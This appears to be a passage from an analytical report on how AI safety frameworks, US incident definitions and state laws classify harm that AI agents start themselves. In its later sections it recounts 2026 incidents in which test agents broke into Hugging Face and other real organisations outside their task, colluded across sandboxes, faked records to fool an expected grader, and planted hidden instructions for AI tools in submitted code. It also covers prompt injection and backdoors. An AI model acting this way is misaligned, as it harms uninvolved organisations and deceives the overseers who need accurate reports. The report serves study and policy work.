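Several developers' thresholds for weapons still describe human attackers in some detail. Zhang quotes the policies as of April 2026. Anthropic's policy describes attackers ranging from people with undergraduate science degrees to well-resourced and well-staffed groups. Meta's describes attackers ranging from small cells with low or moderate skill to groups with extensive resources. Google DeepMind's refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN weapons and to well-resourced states for cyberattacks. For cyber risks, Meta's policy also compares a model with teams of human experts that would need a month or more for a task. Zhang finds no explicit description of an attacker in xAI's policy.

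These quotations show how much the template shapes thresholds for weapons. Zhang surveyed only the policies' provisions on misuse, so the quotations are not evidence that the policies omit AI-initiated harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, for example, also addresses misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. xAI's risk framework of August 2025 treated loss of control as a separate risk from malicious use. One of its release conditions was that a model lie less than half the time on an honesty test. This condition is lenient, but unlike most thresholds, which concern only capabilities, it concerns how the model tends to behave.

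The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice departs further from the template because developers that follow it must assess loss of control, a risk that needs no attacker. The code, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, also requires them to assess three other systemic risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 2026, to meet this code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It uses the same four categories as the Preparedness Framework and applies alongside it, but sets a lower bar for severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This includes cases where a model evades its developer's or user's controls, or acts autonomously in ways that would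 amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did the same. The comparison lets OpenAI treat the model as the actor without deciding whether it has criminal intent.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. A model in the first tier can complete multi-step tasks and deceives people only in narrow scenarios where testers heavily prompt it. A model in the second is roughly as capable as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. A model in the third outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, can work autonomously for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

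The newer policy's tiers for cyber and CBRN risks largely copy the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the tier corresponding to High cyber capability puts more emphasis on the human attacker. It describes "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", whereas OpenAI had written only that the model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

The table compares the main thresholds in OpenAI's three policies. The last column gives OpenAI's general deployment rule for loss of control and potential responses for the research categories.

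| Threshold | Who acts | What is measured | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: model autonomy, critical | The model, in one case with minimal instruction | Ability to survive and replicate, escape, or do AI research | No further development until mitigations reduce the risk |
| 2025: biological and chemical, High | A novice with the model's help | Help beyond the tools of 2021 | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release |
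| 2025: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert with the model's help, or a model connected to equipment | Ability to create a novel threat or complete the production cycle | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| 2025: cybersecurity, High | Not specified | Automation of attacks or of finding and exploiting flaws | As for High biology, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use |
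| 2025: cybersecurity, Critical | The model, in one case with a goal from outside | Ability to attack well-protected systems | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
| 2025: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers with the model's help | Gain equal to a capable engineering assistant for each researcher | Security controls |
| 2025: long-range autonomy (research) | The model, without human direction | Ability to carry out a High-level threat | Misalignment report for models with High or Critical capability |
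| 2025: autonomous replication (research) | The model, instructed or on its own initiative | Ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown | Conversion to a tracked category |
| 2026: loss of control, tier 3 | The model | Skill, sustained autonomy and stealth | No deployment unless mitigations make the risk acceptable |

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company said that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the decision because Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and another unreleased model had breached Hugging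 Face.

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework that matter most here date largely from 2023. That year's critical level for cybersecurity already covered models that find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention", but only if they did so "across all software projects". The 2025 version lowered this requirement to many well-protected critical systems and otherwise changed little. The equivalent wording on biological weapons is also from 2023, but the list of safeguards against a misaligned model is from 2025.

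OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November 2026. It rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on 1 September. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify new practices for documenting safety before training continues. The High and Critical labels were still in use on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, but this is weak evidence by itself because a new version could have kept them. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

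In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached Critical capability, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update. OpenAI instead discussed the safeguards for Critical capabilities in the Astra announcement, with separate sections on cyber abuse and on alignment and monitoring.

Until a new version is released, outsiders can't check whether its thresholds for weapons will cover an AI system that acts on its own initiative. OpenAI's other publications since August give more attention to the model as a source of harm. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that in September the company released a separate framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised safeguards by the stages of a model's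 life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. Under this arrangement, OpenAI considers what a model itself might do even if the model hasn't crossed the cyber threshold.

### Cases between the categories

Suppose a developer uses a model internally for drug research, and the model begins to acquire materials for a dangerous pathogen without being asked. The model has High biological capability but only modest hacking skills. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the developer to secure the model against theft. It requires safeguards against misuse only before external release, and in this case there is no malicious user for them to stop. At the High level, the framework explicitly requires safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity, so that requirement does not cover this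 model.

The research categories only partly close this gap. OpenAI's autonomous replication category excludes any harm that also uses a tracked capability, so it does not cover harm from a model that relies on its skill in biology. Long-range autonomy fits better because it covers any High-level threat that a model carries out without human direction, but it is the entry for which OpenAI lists only a potential response. The threshold table describes what could happen if a model combined cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, but it has no such passage for biology.

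The newer policy has a similar division. OpenAI defines CBRN risk to include accidents as well as attacks and mentions malicious actors only as an example, so the definition could cover an AI system that tries to obtain a weapon. The second CBRN tier, however, is about help for novices. The third includes a model that completes the whole cycle without human intervention, and its examples include acquisition and deployment. The definition of loss of control would cover a killing by the model, but the tiers for that risk measure task skill and stealth and don't mention weapons. A model could therefore be at the second tier for both risks, able to coach a novice in making a known pathogen and to evade its monitors, and no tier would describe the combination.

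A developer could argue that it needs no special category for this combination, because monitors that reliably block unauthorised purchases would stop a model from buying either weapon materials or more computing power. This is reasonable if the developer applies such monitoring to every capable model, but less convincing if the safeguards depend on which threshold a model has crossed, as they do in the 2025 framework.

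Research agents that sabotage their developer are another difficult case. A model with High self-improvement capability might do much of a company's engineering and quietly insert flaws in the code. The Preparedness Framework requires only security controls at that capability level, and Stein-Perlman tentatively wishes it also required misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI's newer policy covers this case better, because it lists hidden flaws that survive expert review as an example of its second tier for loss of control. OpenAI also applies that policy to some models it uses only internally, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight.

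Cases that fit two categories, such as a misaligned model recruiting a criminal, are less of a problem. OpenAI notes that refusals and usage monitoring, which it developed to counter malicious users, can also limit what a misaligned model does with its own or another model's capabilities.

The cinema booking agent is still hard to classify. A company has released it to the public, and for external deployment of a system with High cyber capability, the 2025 table requires only safeguards against misuse, which the fan's innocent request would pass. The newer definition of loss of control fits the agent's conduct better, since a person who took the seats the same way might well be guilty of theft, but two cinema seats are worth far less than $1 billion in losses.

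## When an AI system counts as the one that started the harm

The size of a harm doesn't affect who started it. The booking agent's theft of two cinema seats is AI-initiated harm, just as a billion-dollar disaster would be, because neither the fan nor any outside adversary directed the agent to break into the server.

When a harm involves an AI agent, asking who did it combines four questions: who set the goal, who chose the harmful means, who carried them out, and who is responsible. When a burglar picks a lock for himself, he is the answer to all four, but with an agent the answers can differ.

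The ticket reseller set the goal of getting seats to resell and chose a break-in as the means. His agent carried it out, and he is responsible for it. The film fan also set a goal, but the agent both chose the break-in and carried it out. Responsibility is harder to assign in the fan's case. The company that released the agent is the obvious candidate, and a court might find the fan careless, but nobody can fine or imprison the agent.

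Whether a harm is AI-initiated depends on whether an AI system chose the harmful means. Who carried them out can't settle the question, since an agent did so in both cases. Responsibility doesn't settle it either, because a company can be at fault for an attack that nobody in the company ordered. TechRadar reports that Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software around its models for its agents' unauthorised actions.

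A sensible rule is that people direct an action when they ask for the harm itself, or for an act that plainly involves it, even if they leave the details to the agent. Every instruction leaves some of the means to the agent. The reseller, for example, didn't name the flaw in the server or write the code that exploited it. If a person had to specify every command before the attack counted as theirs, almost no harm by agents would be misuse. "Break into the server" meets this standard. "Get me two seats" doesn't, and "get me two seats, whatever it takes" probably doesn't either, although it makes harm more likely.

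AI-initiated harm also differs from loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI system. The booking agent started the harm, but there was no lasting loss of control because its company could still switch it off the same afternoon. People could also lose control of a harm that a person started, for example if a criminal released an agent that nobody, including him, could stop.

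### The October 2026 definition of a control incident

The US agencies NIST, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure) introduced the term "control incident" and define it in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to, as ExecutiveGov explains. The label does not mean that the systems outperform people at everything.

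In an SI control incident, at least one agent "takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those limits to define the task's scope or to ensure human oversight. The incident can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company.

A control incident doesn't require harm. An agent that escapes its sandbox has caused one even if it touches nothing outside. The agencies reserve "near-miss" for an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. There must be a limit for the agent to breach, though, so if an operator had allowed everything, an agent could harm somebody on its own initiative without causing a control incident.

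The word "implicit" makes such cases rare. Nobody writes a ban on burglary into a booking agent's instructions, so a definition limited to written rules would miss the most obvious offences. But a company that had quietly tolerated aggressive tactics could invent an implicit limit after a victim complained and claim that its agent had exceeded its task. The agencies' advice to state each agent's task and restrictions clearly would make that excuse harder to use. The agencies also leave "significant" fairly open and list severity scores as future work.

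"Uninstructed" is narrower than "unauthorised". It means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" told the agent to do what it did. Suppose a scalper hides text in a web page about the premiere, telling any agent that reads it to break into the ticketing server and send him two tickets. The fan's agent reads the page and obeys. Planting instructions in material that an AI system will read is called prompt injection. The operator never authorised the break-in, but the agencies count it as instructed because the scalper told the agent to do it.

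They also exclude intentionally backdoored models, which an attacker has tampered with in advance so that they misbehave when a particular trigger appears. The agencies state both exclusions in a footnote without arguing for them, but there is a good practical reason to separate these cases. If an attacker was behind the action, investigators can look for that person and engineers can close the route the attacker used, but otherwise they need to examine the model's training and the limits around it. The footnote says only that such actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so it seems an incident could still count if an agent follows a planted instruction and then does something worse that the attacker never asked for.

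The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target. One event can be both. The break-in for the fan is a control incident for the company that runs the agent and a cybersecurity incident for the cinema. A control incident can happen without a breach of computer security, for instance when an agent, without permission, makes a payment, moves a machine or contacts an outsider.

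Five months earlier, *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), had proposed a simpler division. One category, with "AI as the object", covered attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection. The other, with "AI as the subject", covered harm from their use or failure. This second category combined criminals who use a model to make a bioweapon with malfunctions such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. The October definition separates the reseller's break-in from the fan's, but the slides would have put both in the second category, even though only the reseller wanted a crime.

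The broader category may remain in use alongside the new one. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a two-part update of its general guidance on incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### What an investigator can tell

The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions is much harder to draw in a real case than in a hypothetical one. An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, has argued that it is hard to apply because an agent's intent is often unknown when the incident happens. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, which summarises the argument in Arabic, reports that the investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions to work from, and should first ask whose credentials the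 agent used. In that log, an agent deceived by an attacker looks like any hijacked account, except that it works faster.

This worry has independent support. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop where participants warned that ordinary network and device monitoring may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised agent actions. They also pointed out that incidents can be hard to reproduce because an AI system may behave differently when investigators recreate the conditions.

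The objection is partly mistaken, though, because the agencies' test depends on whether somebody gave an instruction, not on what the agent intended. In a prompt injection, the instruction is text that the agent read, so a complete record of what it read will contain that text. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker planted it before the incident, and the log may show only a harmless-looking trigger.

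This makes it easier to show that a break-in was instructed than that it was not. An investigator who finds the scalper's hidden text has good reason to classify the break-in as instructed, but one who finds no instruction may have searched poorly. Any count of control incidents therefore probably includes some attacks whose instructions nobody found. The opposite error is also possible, since a company may find it less embarrassing to report that a criminal tricked its agent than that the agent broke in unprompted.

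Better records would help with both errors. The National Law Review notes that the agencies recommend tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct an agent's steps, along with checks by people and by models from a different family. Eurasia Review calls for incident reports to separate what an agent did from researchers' hypotheses about what it intended. The cinema, however, will seldom have the agent's log. It can see only the intrusion, and it has to change the same passwords whether a person or an AI system was behind it.

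TechRadar calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot. The criticism is fair for the cinema, which needs to know how to respond to an intrusion. It is less persuasive as an objection to the definition, because measuring how often agents overstep without an attacker's help requires leaving out cases that involve attackers.

### Crimes without a human criminal

Legislators in California and New York borrowed from criminal law instead. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act now defines the term in nearly the same way. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill or replace its whole text with California's law, then settled for replacing much of it.

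Governor Hochul signed the amendments to New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the result as the act's final version.

Under both laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of three things:

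- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- engage in conduct, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause follows the human-attacker template because it covers a model that provides assistance to someone. New York's original wording was broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* quotes a version that covered harm "through" the creation or use of such a weapon and did not specify who made it. Under the final text, a model that built a weapon without assisting anyone would be covered only if it came under one of the other two clauses.

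An exclusion in the law also reflects the human-attacker template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that is otherwise publicly accessible. The exclusion applies the comparison with existing tools that Kapoor and colleagues recommended for open models. Legislators applied it to the information a model gives people, and it makes little sense for actions a model takes by itself.

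The clause on unsupervised conduct comes closest to describing AI-initiated harm, but it depends on whether anyone supervised the AI, not on who chose the crime. If a gang ordered an agent to extort money from a thousand hospitals and left it running unsupervised, the clause would apply even though this is plainly misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this wording closely in its definition of loss of control, so that definition would cover the same case.

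The official text from the New York State Senate compares what the model does with the same conduct "committed by a human". But the crimes it names usually require a particular state of mind. For example, a person who takes a stranger's coat by mistake has not committed theft. To apply the clause, one has to imagine a human in the AI system's place, and the text does not specify what this human knows or wants.

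Giving the imagined human whatever intent the crime requires would make almost any fatal malfunction count as murder, including a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose, because a human might have misplaced it on purpose. The alternative is to give the imagined human only the mental states that the AI system really has. But if machines have none, nothing they do could count as murder or theft, and most of the clause would never apply.

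A more workable reading is to infer intent from conduct, as a jury does when a human defendant denies everything. Jurors consider whether the defendant planned the act, understood its consequences and tried to hide it. An AI system's conduct can supply the same kind of evidence, without anyone deciding whether it has a mind. I think this is the best reading, but neither statute states it explicitly.

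New York's earlier bill covered conduct that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. The final text replaced that general category with a few named crimes, but left unclear what mental state to imagine the human having. The term "cyberattack" avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the comparison with a human, so a break-in by an AI agent can qualify whatever mental state a human would have needed for the equivalent crime.

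This vagueness matters less than it would in a criminal case, since neither law puts the AI system on trial. The definition determines which risks a developer has to plan for. In New York, the penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with enforcement delayed until January 2027.

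### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to the two cinema stories and three variations, ordered roughly by how much of the harm originates with the agent.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the harmful means | Control incident? | AI-initiated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reseller orders a break-in | The reseller | The reseller | No | No |
| A rival tells an agent to ruin the cinema, and it deletes all the bookings | The rival | The agent, for a harm the rival wanted | No | No |
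| Hidden text tells the fan's agent to break in and send the seats to a scalper | The fan, then the scalper | The scalper | No | No |
| The fan asks for two seats, and the agent breaks in to get them | The fan | The agent | Yes | Yes |
| The agent books free seats as asked, then breaks into the server to run copies of itself | Nobody, for the copying | The agent | Yes | Yes |

The conduct clause in the two state laws would cover all five if the damage were great enough and no human supervised the model. This is useful to a legislator who wants developers to prepare for any catastrophe an unsupervised model might cause, but the clause doesn't distinguish the catastrophes that a model would have prevented by refusing criminal requests.

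The rival's case is less clear than it looks in the table. He asked the agent to ruin the cinema, so it seems fair to treat the deleted bookings as directed even though he never thought of them. But if the agent also disables the fire alarms during a showing and people die, those deaths are AI-initiated because he didn't ask for them, although a court might still hold him responsible. A single event can therefore be partly misuse and partly misalignment, and some researchers, including Richard Ngo, doubt that the distinction is worth drawing.

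The hidden-text case depends on whether the page gave the agent an instruction or only information. An agent that obeys a stranger's web page is badly built, but it did not start the harm. If the page had only listed the server's password and the agent had used it to take the seats, the agent would have started the theft, because nobody directed it. The leaked password would only have made the break-in easier. The agencies seem to agree, since their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error introduced.

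The agent that copies itself can count as having started the harm even though its developer trained it. One objection is that every aim it has came from people in some sense, so perhaps no harm is ever really AI-initiated. The same objection applies to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's researchers attributed to training that had rewarded such behaviour, according to Lebanon24. But causing an aim is different from directing an action. Parents shape their children's characters without ordering what the children later do. If training produces an agent that copies itself and nobody wanted that, the developer may be negligent, but it did not order the copying.

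It can also be hard to tell this case from the fan's. An agent might copy itself because it has learned that extra copies help it finish bookings. The copying would then be another harmful means to a harmless goal. It would be reasonable to say that the agent had an aim nobody gave it only if it kept copying itself when this no longer served any task. The agencies define SI agents as systems that act in service of a specified goal, which fits the fan's agent better than one with an aim of its own. Their definition of a control incident covers both, since it depends only on whether anyone directed the action.

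### Whether an AI system can intend anything

The AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at MIT and elsewhere launched in 2024, classifies risks by the entity that causes them, either a human or an AI system, and separately by intent. The researchers call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. They use a catch-all category where a source is unclear. In the first edition, the documents they reviewed attributed about half the risks to AI systems and about a third to humans.

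Unlike the human-attacker template, this scheme has a category for harm that an AI system causes intentionally. To apply it to the booking agent, coders have to decide whose goal to consider. The harm was unintentional for the fan, who did not expect a break-in, but the agent's plan included getting into the server. Coders who didn't settle this first could classify the same incident report in opposite ways.

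On a functional account, whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the role that outcome plays in producing its behaviour, so an agent can have intentions without being conscious. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a formal test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is a reason for its action, meaning that it would have no reason to prefer that action if an alternative were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

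Researchers could try this on the booking agent by rerunning its task in two versions. In the first, the fan receives two seats whatever the agent does. If the agent stops breaking in, the seats were its reason. In the second, the cinema has already cancelled two other customers' tickets and roped off their seats, so those customers lose out in any case but the fan gains nothing. If the agent still breaks in, disappointing those customers was not its reason. An agent that behaved in both these ways intended to get the seats and did not intend anybody's loss.

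Singer's formula has only one term for intent, so it can't separate the break-in, which the agent intended, from the loss to others, which it did not. Criminal law already deals with such cases. A human who took the seats would be unlikely to escape a theft charge by arguing that he had no ill will toward their owners. Shah and colleagues' test for causing harm "knowingly" sets a lower bar than intent, because a factor that the system could have predicted is enough.

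Some philosophers hold that real intention requires consciousness or understanding, so the functional account won't satisfy them. They may be right about what "intention" means. But whether the agent would break in again under slightly different conditions matters more for preventing the next break-in, and the functional test can help show this.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied heavily on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what would count as evidence. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in the study of scheming, and warn against describing models in mental terms, such as "wants" or "believes", where the evidence doesn't justify it.

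A sentence like "I need to get into the server" in an agent's log is weak evidence about what caused a break-in, even though it reads like a confession. Models learn to write from human text, which is full of people announcing their plans. The evidence is even weaker if someone picked the transcript from thousands of runs because it was striking.

The warning matters less for the agencies' definition, which doesn't describe the agent in mental terms and covers only what it did and whether anyone told it to. It matters more for the two state laws if their readers have to infer intent from conduct, because people very easily see human motives in fluent text. The language of goals is still useful, however. If an agent tries one flaw, fails, tries another, and stops as soon as it has the seats, "it was trying to get the seats" is a good summary and a good basis for predicting what it will do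 next time.

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes applies most strongly to the agent that copies itself, since nobody can tell from a single run whether it did so to complete the booking. Researchers could cancel the booking halfway through, or tell the agent that the fan already has tickets, and see over many runs whether it still copies itself. They would need the same model and environment. The agencies recommend that developers preserve model weights, intermediate checkpoints and environments after an incident, as far as an investigation requires them.

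## The agent incidents of 2026 compared with the template

An AI system can do nearly all the work of an attack that people started. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The company believed that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and estimated that the agent did 80 to 90% of the work. But people chose the targets, tricked the agent by presenting the attack as a test of defences, and approved the main steps.

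The human-attacker template fits this campaign well. The agent gave more than the modest help described in the second assumption, but the spies chose the aim, and Anthropic could respond by closing their accounts. In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute found that agents in their own tests had acted against real people and organisations without anyone telling them to.

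### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI later invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

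The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to separate them from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the models' full ability. The agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, but many of the exercises could not be solved that way. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 exercises that no model had ever solved.

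Agents with impossible exercises looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July one of them found that it could create folders in a software store that all the sandboxes shared, and that other agents could read the folders' names. It asked for help in a folder name, and others replied the same way. Within hours of the first message, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store.

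The agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a second model would review the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. So hundreds of them spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. They built easier versions of the target programs, looked for ways to falsify their records, and set up scripts to report how the scorer behaved after an agent had finished. METR found faked commands or outputs in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it reviewed, though all of these were small tests.

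This effort led the agents to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the public internet. The next day agents exploited flaws in the company's systems and began running their own commands there. About 700 agents eventually took part. OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. The last significant activity was on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

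### What the agents were looking for

Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report in August gave much the same explanation. METR and Redwood agreed that some agents wanted solutions, but concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked.

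Their best evidence on this point comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. A model classified the reasons each agent gave in its written reasoning, and an agent could have several. Ninety-seven agents cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the model had to pick one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

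METR's account fits better with what the agents already had. An agent that can calculate its flag gains little by stealing a copy, and an impossible exercise has no legitimate solution to steal. The percentages are rough, though, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced them, had also taken part in the attack. Written reasoning is also the kind of evidence that Summerfield and colleagues warn against taking at face value.

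According to both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test, not to damage the company. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In this respect, the attack resembles the booking agent's break-in at the cinema.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that outside systems were beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent did refuse to join because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation of a real person. A search of all the transcripts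 found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to do so.

METR's inquiry had limits that affect how far these findings can be relied on. It covered events only up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure on 19 July. The investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

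### Three breaches in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. This was false, because Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

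Three models responded differently when they encountered real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company whose name matched a real company's web address. When it had trouble reaching the fictional target, it broke into the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It did this in four runs. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on.

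- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose login details Claude then used to get further into its systems. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.

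- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Google DeepMind's division of risks, described earlier, would put parts of these incidents in different categories. An agent that attacks a real company because its developer told it everything was simulated has made a mistake, like the agent that burned out a power line because it lacked information. Opus 4.7's conduct after it recognised the real systems looks more like misalignment, though this is debatable because in two of its four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 is harder to place because it had good evidence that the registry was real and explained it away.

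Anthropic says it found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also notes that the newest model behaved best, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month, but with no misunderstanding about internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran two hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

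In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a project run by a real software developer. According to Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, the agent submitted the code with hidden instructions for AI tools and used a second agent that pretended to have reviewed it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports that when people questioned the submission, the agent altered earlier records and considered continuing under another identity. The developer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

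It is not entirely clear how far the agents broke their instructions. Out-Law reports that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, but OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. The deception is easier to judge, because a hacking challenge cannot reasonably be read as permission to deceive an uninvolved developer.

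AISI then moved this kind of test into a simulation, where it could repeat the situation without endangering anyone. On 28 September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both without OpenAI's cyber classifiers.

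By contrast, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI's own figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results could be correct, since the tests differ. A model may learn to respect a clearly marked boundary and still attack outsiders when the boundary is vague or the route is indirect. A single percentage for how often Astra "goes rogue" would obscure that difference.

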